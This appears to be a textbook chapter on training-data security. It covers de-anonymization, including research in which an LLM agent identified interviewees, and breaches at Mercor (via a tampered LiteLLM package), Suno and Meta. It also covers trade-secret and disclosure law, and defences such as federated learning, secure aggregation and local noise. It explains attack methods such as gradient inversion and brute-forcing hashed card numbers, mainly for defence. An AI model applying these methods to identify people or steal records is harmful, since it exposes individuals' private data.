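*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. The attack scored every record by how well it fitted the known ratings and dates, gave more weight to rarely rated films, and accepted the best match only if it was well ahead of the second best. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, it could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of the records.

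For these tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records. They also tried the method with public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), but used only a few dozen people because the site's terms restricted automated collection. They found two very strong matches, and one person's private ratings suggested political and religious views that their public ratings did not reveal. The researchers had no way to confirm the matches and presented the IMDb test as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show what share of subscribers a real attacker could have named.

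Latanya Sweeney had already used linkage to identify patients in a Massachusetts hospital database by comparing it with a public list of voters. Sweeney also estimated that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

These methods needed data in neat columns, but language models can now identify people from ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. When they set each method so that 99% of its claimed matches were correct, their method found 45.1% of the true matches, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The test was easier than many real cases because these users had publicly linked their two profiles before the researchers removed the links.

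Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people in a dataset of interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They ran an AI agent with web search on the 33 interviews that discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify this. In their similar tests on online profiles, each attempt cost $1 to $4. At that price, an attacker can afford to try everyone in a small dataset, not only people they already had a reason to target.

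### Why "weakest" doesn't fit

A single record can be enough for a thief who wants a password, although one payment among two million makes almost no difference when training a substitute model. The share of records an attacker has read is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker may read 99% of a dataset and find nothing useful, or read 1% and find its only valuable key.

The label "weakest" refers only to the attacker's control over the model. An attacker with no such control can still seriously harm people whose passports are in the dataset, and a key in the data may give them full control of a company's cloud account.

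Anyone with an internet connection can read a public dataset, so any internet user is a potential attacker. People have downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times, and neither the publishers nor the people in the images can tell what each downloader did with the data.

The main objection is that these datasets only add another copy of data an attacker could have found elsewhere. Most of the credentials were already on GitHub or the web, and many of the CVs were on image-hosting sites.

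The objection is a fair defence of the publishers, but an extra copy can still do harm. Scattered CVs and old pieces of code are hard to find, whereas a dataset puts millions of them in one place and one format. It may also keep information that has disappeared elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, but the captions for those images were still in the published file. The dead links do show that some removals succeed, at least in keeping the images from people who download the dataset later.

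### What openness makes possible

Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool, and Truffle Security could scan Hugging Face, only because the data was public. Ayrey points out that the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data private, so nobody outside can check it for credentials. Fewer people can read a private dataset, but it may contain just as many passwords, and an employee or a thief may find them first.

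Outside checks of training sets have led to repairs. LAION-5B is a collection of five billion images and captions that developers had used to train well-known image generators. Its publishers took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the links to that material in August 2024. Before publishing its findings, Truffle Security warned the people affected by the most serious leaks. It couldn't write to the owners of all 221,303 credentials, so it also asked the issuing services to cancel them in bulk.

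Hugging Face scans new uploads and emails the publisher when it finds a working credential, but someone still has to act on the warning. Truffle Security's August study found that AWS had already flagged and restricted 929 of the 7,590 working user keys. AWS had flagged at least 112 of them three or more years earlier, but their owners still hadn't cancelled them.

Hong and colleagues worry that audits could also lead developers who see the legal risk to disclose even less about their training data. A company can avoid an embarrassing audit more cheaply by hiding its data than by cleaning it.

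## Training data as a commercial secret

A competitor that obtains a developer's training data can train its own model on the data, or study the data to learn how the developer improves its models. It can profit from either use without attacking the developer's model or harming anyone in the records.

This matters most for data that developers pay people to create. Large language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where competitors can collect it too. Developers then improve the models in a stage called post-training, using material they buy from doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists. Supplying this material has become a large business. Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari* puts the revenue of one supplier, micro1, at about $450 million over twelve months.

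### What a competitor gains

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slides. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and pays consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading the results. For programming tasks, suppliers buy companies' code histories, which contain bugs and the engineers' fixes.

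Suppose a developer wants a model that can investigate suspicious card payments. It pays experienced investigators to write 1,000 practice cases, each with a payment history, a good report and a rubric. If a case takes ten hours at $100 an hour, the set costs $1 million. A competitor who copies it saves that money and the months it takes to recruit investigators and check their work. The rubrics may be worth more than the reports, because a report shows only one good answer, while the competitor can use a rubric to score every answer its own model produces.

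The cases also show what the developer is working on. If 400 of them involve forged invoices, the developer's model was probably bad at spotting forged invoices, or a large customer asked for this feature. A competitor can learn this in an afternoon without training a model.

### Copying the records and learning the method

Some of the most valuable knowledge is about how to choose training data. Suppose the developer has ten million web pages about medicine. It trains fifty small models on different selections and finds that the best results come from using only pages that give reasons for their claims. A competitor who reads that one-sentence rule can apply it to its own pages without running the fifty experiments. Results from the failed experiments would also help the competitor avoid selections that work poorly.

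Stolen records lose value as models improve, since tasks that were once difficult become easy. They may also address the weaknesses of one developer's model better than another's. A stolen method can stay useful for longer, and its use is harder to trace. Membership inference can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular collection, but it can't show that a competitor copied a rule rather than discovering it independently.

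Obtaining a document that describes only the method, such as the bank's labelling guide, is not a training-data access attack. But someone with the records can work out part of the method. The mix of subjects shows what the developer chose to include, and the rubrics show what it rewards. It is harder to work out why the developer left other records out, because those records are missing.

### How attackers reached Mercor

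Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires specialists to create training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In March 2026, attackers copied data from its systems after tampering with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a post on LiteLLM's website by its chief executive and chief technology officer, describes how the attack began. LiteLLM's automated system for building new versions used a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to run, so the system ran one that attackers had already compromised. The scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and the company believes the attackers took them that way.

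On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public site for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each computer it ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent what it found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

Forty minutes was long enough to reach many companies. Nolan cites the security firm Snyk's estimate that people download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even one million a day would mean about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though not all would have been the newest version. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package were safe because it specified exact versions of the software it needed.

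Removing the malicious versions didn't cancel the credentials they had already stolen. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected specialists, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, but the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data, although researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had begun working together.

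The size of the theft is also uncertain. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* says Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes on its website, while SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) puts the group's claim at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. A complaint summarised in *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's page about a lawsuit over the breach, gives a fuller breakdown, but it takes its figures from public reporting and so doesn't independently confirm them.

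Mercor published its own findings on 25 June (Mercor (2026)). The table compares them with the claims.

| | Claimed or reported | Confirmed by Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 4 terabytes | An intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gave no total |
| Specialists' data | 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million specialists |
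| Code and internal systems | 939 gigabytes | No details |
| Customers' data | Unconfirmed reports of exposed datasets and secret projects | "Very limited" impact on customer information |

On these figures, nearly three-quarters of the claimed data was video and identity documents, and training data has no separate entry. There could still have been a serious loss of commercial secrets, because text takes up little space. The thousand rubrics in the card-payment example would fit in a few megabytes.

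Mercor said the impact on customers was small because many of them have specialists work directly on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, since Mercor may never hold a copy of an answer that a doctor types into a developer's system. But Mercor's staff could still have discussed the project on Slack. Mercor told each customer privately what it had found, and its public statement doesn't say whether the intruder copied any rubrics or training records.

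### What happened afterwards

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report that Mint summarised. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) notes. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*.

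In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Meta. In July, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of Mercor's finances, reported that Meta had not resumed work with the company. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended the relationship. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, but it didn't explain this in its statement.

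Other customers evidently kept buying. The same Chinese report, citing The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that develop large AI models. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Bộ 3 tỷ phú trẻ nhất thế giới tăng gấp đôi*. That was double its valuation before the breach. The growth shows that developers still needed what Mercor sells, but they may have stayed despite losing secrets.

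Mercor's contractors sued the company. A proposed class action filed on 1 April alleged that the breach affected more than 40,000 people. According to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, the suit also accused Mercor of failing to encrypt sensitive data, restrict access to it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. Some plaintiffs alleged that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Others alleged that Mercor had trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it follows the law.

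### Whether a competitor gained anything

Wired cautioned at the time that it was unclear how much the data would help a competitor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) was more dramatic, warning that the thieves might have the training methods behind leading language models. Mercor's later findings neither confirm nor rule out that possibility.

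According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the sellers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy they could also sell to others. That was less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day (over $1.5 million), so the files would have been very cheap if they covered a substantial share of its projects. Kannegieter stresses that outsiders did not know how much of the stolen material was training data and how much was information about people.

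The price is weak evidence of what the files contain, because thieves can sell the same files repeatedly and a buyer risks prosecution for files that are hard to inspect beforehand. Meta's pause is also weak evidence, because a cautious customer would stop sharing secrets before it knew what the intruder had taken. No later account, including Mercor's findings in June and reports on its business in December, identifies a competitor that used the files.

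### Mercor's sales to Chinese developers

A separate dispute began over data that Mercor sells. ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that supply training data to Chinese AI developers. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, although EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this estimate covers much more than reinforcement learning environments.

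*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова), a Russian report based on Forbes, says that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI, two competing suppliers, criticised Mercor in early December 2026 for selling to Chinese customers. It also says that Mercor's chief executive confirmed the sales but put them at less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic. One per cent of Mercor's first-half revenue would be about $6 million. Its sales in the region may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking more Chinese model developers as clients.

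These sales are not a training-data access attack if Mercor has the right to sell the data. They still reduce what a thief would gain, just as a stand-in collection of PDF files reduced the value of PDFrate's own. A Chinese developer that can legally buy good practice tasks has less reason to steal them. But it can't legally buy another developer's confidential orders, which reveal that developer's priorities and weaknesses. The most important accusation is therefore that a supplier reuses one customer's confidential work for another. Mercor's rivals have a commercial interest in making its customers worry about this.

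### The Suno leak

In July 2026, reports described a leak at Suno, whose software generates songs. The stolen code reportedly pointed to the sources of Suno's training music. Code that collects training data has to specify where to find it, so a thief can learn a lot about a dataset without copying the data itself.

A list of sources helps a competitor build a similar collection faster, and it may give a record company evidence of copyright infringement. Major record companies had sued Suno for infringement in 2024, and Suno had acknowledged in court that year that its training data included essentially all the reasonably good music files available on the open internet. Suno's broad use of online music was therefore already public, but specific sources are more damaging because they can help a copyright owner show which recordings a company copied and how it obtained them.

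Mercor's customers mainly feared that competitors would see their methods. Suno also had to worry about the people whose work was in its training data, and improving its model can't protect it from them.

### What trade-secret law requires

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union adopted a similar test the same year. Rubrics, selection rules and collections of expert answers can qualify.

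Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, and a theft doesn't automatically end the protection. The owner can sue the thief and any competitor who uses the information knowing, or having reason to know, that it was stolen. But the owner has to show what precautions it took. If the contractors' allegations about encryption and access at Mercor were true, they could also weaken a trade-secret claim by Mercor. A customer would point to its own precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and keeping work on its own platform. Some suppliers and customers also withhold the customer's identity from workers. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor's specialists often don't know whose model they are training.

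Trade secret law doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product it obtained lawfully. Stolen methods are therefore hard to protect in practice, because the owner has to prove that a competitor copied an idea it could have developed itself. Protection also ends once information becomes generally known, so a court order does little after stolen files have spread across the internet.

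### What developers have to publish

Two laws require developers to disclose information about their training data that they might prefer to keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required disclosures about the training data of generative AI systems available to people in the state.

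| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most content, and general descriptions of private data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | General ranges |
| Legal status | Whether the developer licensed data from rights holders, and how it respected copyright opt-outs | Whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
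| Preparation | How the developer removed illegal content | Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose |

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish their training records, their rubrics or the exact mixture of data. The AI Act explicitly takes account of trade secrets and requires a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, though it requires only a high-level summary. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California just before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

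### Whether the summaries help attackers

These summaries give an attacker a weak form of summary access. They are unlikely to reveal individual records, because an attacker would need exact figures, not broad ranges, to work out a missing salary from an average.

They also do little to help someone who wants a substitute model. The bank's fraud detector is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI, so neither law requires the bank to publish anything about it. An attacker who knows the main websites in a large language model's training data would still have to pay to train a copy, and could download an open model instead.

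A list of web domains could be more useful for poisoning. An attacker who knows that a small website supplied text for one model could try to add misleading pages to it before the developer collects data for the next. They would still need write access to the site. The least obvious domains on the list are the most useful to an attacker, who could have guessed the largest sites without it.

The California summary may also help with membership inference, because it includes the period when the developer collected the data. The dates make it easier to choose comparison articles that the model didn't train on. A copyright owner could use the same information to investigate a developer.

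A summary that names a supplier could show thieves where to look for the records. The risk is real, since the attack on Mercor, a single company, affected several developers. But news reports had already named Mercor's customers, so leaving the supplier out of a summary would have hidden very little. A developer can reduce the risk by describing purchased data in general terms where the law allows.

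Copyright owners are best placed to use these summaries, and the EU summary is explicitly meant to help them. Disclosure creates a legal risk for developers, but it also reduces a thief's leverage, because a company that has already named its main sources has less to fear from a threat to publish them.

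## Protecting training data while it is collected

Training data usually passes through several other places before it reaches the database where a company keeps it. For example, a card payment starts in a shop's terminal and crosses the card network's computers. At the bank, one program may write it to a temporary file, another may turn it into features, and a contractor may receive a copy to label. The database may have strict rules about who can read it, but these don't apply to the temporary file or the contractor's laptop.

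The bank can delete the copies it knows about, but it can't take back a copy somebody else has made, so controls that act early are especially useful. If the bank removes a password from a record before first saving the record, the password can't leak from any later copy.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta lost control of a copy of this kind in 2026. In April it began installing software on its US employees' computers for its Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted to train AI agents to do office tasks, even small ones such as choosing from a dropdown menu. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) recalls that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth,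 promised the data would be "tightly controlled".

Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported in May that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that US employees received, including those from colleagues abroad. One employee analysed the log files and concluded that MCI collected web addresses, code changes and copied text as well, and stored them unencrypted. Others repeated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

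In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. In its memo, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta said it remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review".

On 18 June, Meta discovered that anyone in the company could open some of the data. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, reports that Meta addressed the problem within four hours, but the first fix failed and Meta had to restrict access again. According to an internal document cited in a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, the exposed material included prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. Quartz (2026), citing an employee, adds tax and medical records. But in the comment Reuters quotes, the employee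 says only that they had opened such records on a work computer, and nobody has confirmed that the exposed data included them.

Meta paused the programme on 22 June and said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. It was still investigating, so the statement doesn't rule out misuse. If nobody exploited the data, this wasn't a training-data access attack, but every employee had the access needed for one.

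The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* describes Bosworth's later, fuller explanation. He said that only a handful of people had access to the original data, but a researcher who worked with it had put a transformed copy in the wrong place inside the company. He also said there was no outside intrusion and that Meta didn't suspect foul play. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but hadn't said whether it had trained any models on the data.

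If Bosworth is right, tighter permissions on the original store would not have prevented the exposure, because the researcher needed to read the data for work. Encrypting the store would not have helped either, because the researcher would have received readable data. Meta needed a rule that only a few named people can open a new copy by default. It also needed to put less into the recordings, because people will sometimes break such a rule.

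### Collecting less

Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026) points out that keystrokes and screenshots often contain secrets, and that every extra piece of data adds work, such as controlling access to it and deciding when to delete it. A company that collects less data has fewer secrets to protect and less of this work to do.

The bank can often keep the useful part of a record and drop the rest. Its fraud detector uses the distance between a shop and the customer's home, so the bank can calculate this distance when the payment arrives and leave the address out of the training table. But if an engineer later thinks of a better feature that needs the address, the bank can't calculate it for two million old payments.

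Meta said MCI focused on how people use computers, not on what was on their screens. If so, Meta could have recorded clicks and menu choices without the text of messages, or paid people to do invented tasks in accounts that held nothing private. The misplaced copy would then have contained few secrets, but the agents might also have learned less. The employee who analysed the logs argued that the full recordings could teach a model which menu item to choose and where to paste the result, as well as how to click.

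Bosworth has since said that the programme gathered too much of the same thing, and that variety matters far more than volume. Meta could probably have collected much less data with little loss, for example by recording a few hours of each kind of task instead of everyone's whole working day.

### Removing passwords and names

A company can also filter out credentials and identifying details before it saves the data. The filter works best on the device that produces the data, because a filter that runs overnight on the server leaves a day of unfiltered records in temporary storage.

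Cloud keys are fairly easy to catch because many have a recognisable format. Passwords are harder, because although recording software can skip anything typed into a password box, it won't recognise a password that someone types into a chat with a colleague. If a filter removes 99% of the 10,000 working credentials in a dataset, 100 remain, and a thief may need only one. When a filter finds a credential, the company should cancel it as well as delete it, in case there is another copy. A stricter filter will catch more credentials, but it will also delete harmless text that looks like a key, including code the model needs to learn from.

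Names and account numbers cause a different problem, because the bank needs to know which payments belong to the same customer. It can replace each card number with a code. If it makes the code with a hash, a standard function that is impractical to reverse, a thief can still apply the hash to every possible card number and look for matches. A 16-digit card number has one check digit, and the first six digits can identify the issuer, so only nine digits are unknown. An ordinary computer can test those billion possibilities quickly. The bank can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash and storing the key separately from the data.

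Even without names or account numbers, an attacker can often identify people by linking datasets, as with the Netflix ratings. Work records are especially easy to link because colleagues know so much about each other. Suppose a company has 20,000 employees and a nameless recording shows that its subject is a product manager (1 in 50), works in the Seattle office (1 in 20) and was on leave in early May (1 in 40). If these details are independent, the expected number of employees who match by chance is

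20,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/40 = 0.5

A colleague who knows all three facts about someone can be fairly confident that the recording is that person's. The name of a small project alone may identify its author. A company can make records vaguer by replacing dates with months and job titles with departments, but a fraud detector given only the month of each payment can't detect six purchases in an hour.

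Removing names can also prevent a company from protecting people by deleting their data. Meta told staff it would "dissociate" MCI data from identifying information, so it couldn't look up or delete one person's data. Paul and Sterling note that European law requires companies to be able to do this. A colleague who found the misplaced copy might still identify an employee from their private conversations, while Meta would have no way to find and remove those conversations.

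### Encrypting transfers

Encryption in transit stops someone on the network from reading data as it moves between computers. The software is free and needs little extra computing. However, the receiving computer decrypts the data, so encryption in transit doesn't protect the temporary file that computer then writes.

The bank can close part of this gap by encrypting each record at the source so that only the permanent database can decrypt it. The computers in between then can't read or filter the records, so the bank has to remove passwords and unneeded details before encrypting them.

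Neither kind of encryption would have prevented the exposure at Meta, which happened after an authorised person had received the data.

### Limiting what annotators and suppliers receive

Annotators, the people who label data, have to see at least some of it. Fortune (2025) covered a report in which contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI said they could see users' private information. Meta replied that it had strict policies on access to personal data for employees and contractors. Such a policy can restrict what contractors are allowed to do with a conversation, but it doesn't remove private information from the conversations they review.

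The bank can limit each annotator to a slice of the data. If 40 people share two million payments equally, a stolen login exposes 50,000 payments instead of the whole table. A random slice spreads each customer's payments among many annotators, so none of them sees enough to identify the customer easily. But it is also a representative sample of the table, which a thief needs to train a good substitute model. If the bank instead gives each annotator one region, a stolen slice is less useful for training a substitute but contains the full history of each customer in that region. Annotators also do better work with the full history, because a payment may look suspicious only beside the customer's other payments.

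Splitting work between companies involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach each year, independently of the others. With one supplier, the bank has a 2% chance of losing everything it sent out. With five suppliers, each holding a fifth of the data, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, but each breach exposes only a fifth of the records. The expected share of records lost is 2% in both cases, but a complete loss is much less likely with five suppliers. However, all five need a copy of the labelling guide, so splitting the work makes the guide about five times as likely to leak.

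Annotators can also work on the bank's own system, as many of Mercor's specialists do for its customers, so the supplier never receives a file. The bank then has to build and run the labelling software. A dishonest annotator can still photograph the screen, but photographing all 50,000 payments would be slow.

Contracts can require a supplier to delete data by a certain date, report breaches promptly, and get permission before passing work to another company. They give the bank grounds to sue and help show that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, but they don't stop thieves, who aren't bound by them. An audit can check who has logins and whether old files are still on the main server, but it can't prove that nobody kept a copy. To trace leaks, the bank can add a few invented payments to each supplier's slice. If one of them later appears for sale, the bank knows which slice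 leaked. The bank has to remove the invented payments before training.

### Keeping data on the device with federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations or devices train a shared model without sending their records to a central server. Suppose five banks want a joint fraud detector. Each round of training works like this:

1. A central server sends the current model to every bank.
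2. Each bank uses its own payments to calculate an update to the model's parameters.
3. Each bank sends its update to the server and keeps its payments.
4. The server averages the updates and changes the shared model accordingly.

The banks repeat this until the model stops improving. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write the aim as

minimise Σ p_c L(w, D_c) over w

where D_c is bank c's data, L is the average error on it, and p_c is the bank's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are usually proportional to the number of records, so a bank with half of all the payments has a weight of 0.5. An update can be the gradient from a single training step, a method called FedSGD, or the total change after several steps, called FedAvg.

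There is no central table of payments to steal, and no one makes copies of the payments to build one. If Meta had trained a model this way, the raw recordings could have stayed on employees' laptops, where the researcher couldn't have copied them. But laptops are poorly suited to training large models, and researchers can't check the data for mistakes or add labels because they don't have it. Each participant also still has to protect its own records.

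### Recovering records from model updates

Anyone who sees a model update has summary access to the participant's training data. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs the records from the update.

When an update comes from a single record, the server can sometimes recover that record by division alone, as an informed adversary does with logistic regression. Suppose a bank calculates its update from one fraudulent payment with features (4, 3), and the model gave the payment an 80% chance of fraud. The prediction error e is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the update contains e times each feature, followed by e itself: −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 4 and 3. The negative sign of e shows that the label was fraud. Diana and colleagues describe the same division for the first layer of many neural networks.

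Mixing records makes this harder. Suppose the update also includes a legitimate payment with features (1, 1) and a predicted fraud probability of 10%, so e is 0.1. The totals are now −0.7, −0.5 and −0.1, and the division gives (7, 5), a payment that never happened. A badly reconstructed photograph usually looks wrong, but the server cannot tell from the values (7, 5) that this payment is false.

Diana and colleagues solved this problem for a malicious server, which changes the model it sends out. Many neural networks contain units that react only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and the server can choose where the boundaries lie. If one unit reacts to payments above £300 and another to payments above £400, the server can compare their gradients to isolate the payments in between. A mathematical test then shows whether exactly one payment is in that range. If there are more, the server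 moves the boundaries and tries again in the next round. The attack recovered exact records and labels from large batches of tabular data, and the server could tell which reconstructions were correct. The server needed to know the range of each feature, but it didn't need any similar data. The attack assumes that participants use the model they receive without checking it, and that they send the gradient from a single step.

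An honest-but-curious server follows the rules and studies the updates it receives. It has to guess the records and adjust the guess until it produces nearly the same update:

minimise d(∇ℓ(y, x, w), u) over x and y

Here u is the real update and d measures the distance between two updates. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found this the most practical kind of attack on images because it needs no special access, but its results were poor. Larger batches and larger images made the results worse. In their error bound, one term grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from 1 image to 64 multiplies that term by eight. Training for several steps before sending an update also helped participants resist the attack. Malicious servers could do much better, but participants could easily detect the changes these servers made to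 the model.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient inversion with an honest server, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from one image, and the attacker knew its label. The attack failed against three object detectors trained normally, and it recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image classifiers. However, small design choices could reverse the result. In an older network, changing the order of operations inside each block made the images recoverable.

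Five of the seven researchers on that study work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that one provider might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, and the project wasn't extended. The researchers worry that such decisions can rest on exaggerated fears. But the hospital model used tables, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply there because they tested only images. For tables, the attack by Diana and colleagues is a good reason for concern if the server might be dishonest.

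Attackers can also recover text from updates. *DAGER*, a 2024 attack, could recover up to 128 sentences from one update, but it failed when the batch contained too many tokens for the size of the model. *SOMP* (2026) introduced a way to separate texts that an update mixes together, using less computation. Sending smaller updates doesn't reliably prevent these attacks. Many developers fine-tune a language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. In *MineGrad* (2026), a server recovered words and word fragments from LoRA updates, though in one set-up it recovered only four from each layer it examined.

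### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total of the updates, which is all it needs. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and −1, and the secret numbers are 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and −3 for B and C.

| Bank | Real update | What the bank adds | What the server receives |
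|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +7 + 4 | 16 |
| B | 2 | −7 − 3 | −8 |
| C | −1 | −4 + 3 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the correct total, but it can't learn anything useful about A's update from the 16. Real systems use much larger random numbers and do this for every parameter. They also need a way to remove the leftover random numbers if a bank loses its connection partway through a round.

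The protection depends on the number of honest participants. If banks A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from the total to find C's. A malicious server could also send A and B a model designed to produce updates of zero, so that the total is C's update alone. To prevent this, the banks have to check that they all received the same model.

The combined updates can also reveal records by themselves. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the rules and sees only the combined updates. The attacker recovered other participants' training sentences with 100% precision, meaning that every sentence reported was real, though the attacker may have missed others. Because this attack never uses individual updates, hiding them doesn't stop it.

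Participants can add random noise to their updates so that the total satisfies differential privacy, but this makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation also hides poisoned updates, because the server sees only the total and so can't tell who sent what or reject an update that looks very different from the rest.

### Local noise and synthetic data

Another way to protect people is to make the collected records partly false. With local noise, each device changes its data at random before sending it. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 employees use a medical website at work. Each computer sends the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the company can work out the real share p:

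0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.40, so p = 0.30

The noise typically puts this estimate off by about one percentage point, whereas true answers from every computer would have given the exact share. A thief who steals the answers and sees "yes" beside Anna's name can raise their estimate of the chance that she uses the site from 30% to only 56%. In differential privacy terms, ε is about 1.1, because each answer is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false.

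Unlike noise added during training, local noise protects the stored records themselves, so a thief who copies the entire table gets only the altered answers. The protection weakens if each computer answers again every day with new noise, because the thief can infer the likely true answer from the one that computer gives more often. Local noise is also hard to apply to complex data. An email with a quarter of its words replaced at random would be of little use for training and might still identify its author.

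Synthetic data consists of invented records produced by a generator, a model that has learned the patterns in real records. The bank could give a contractor a million synthetic payments for testing software and keep the real ones to itself. But somebody has to collect real payments first to train the generator, so synthetic data only protects copies made after the original collection. A generator can also reproduce a real record almost exactly, particularly an unusual one. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this, but makes it harder to preserve rare patterns such as new kinds of fraud.

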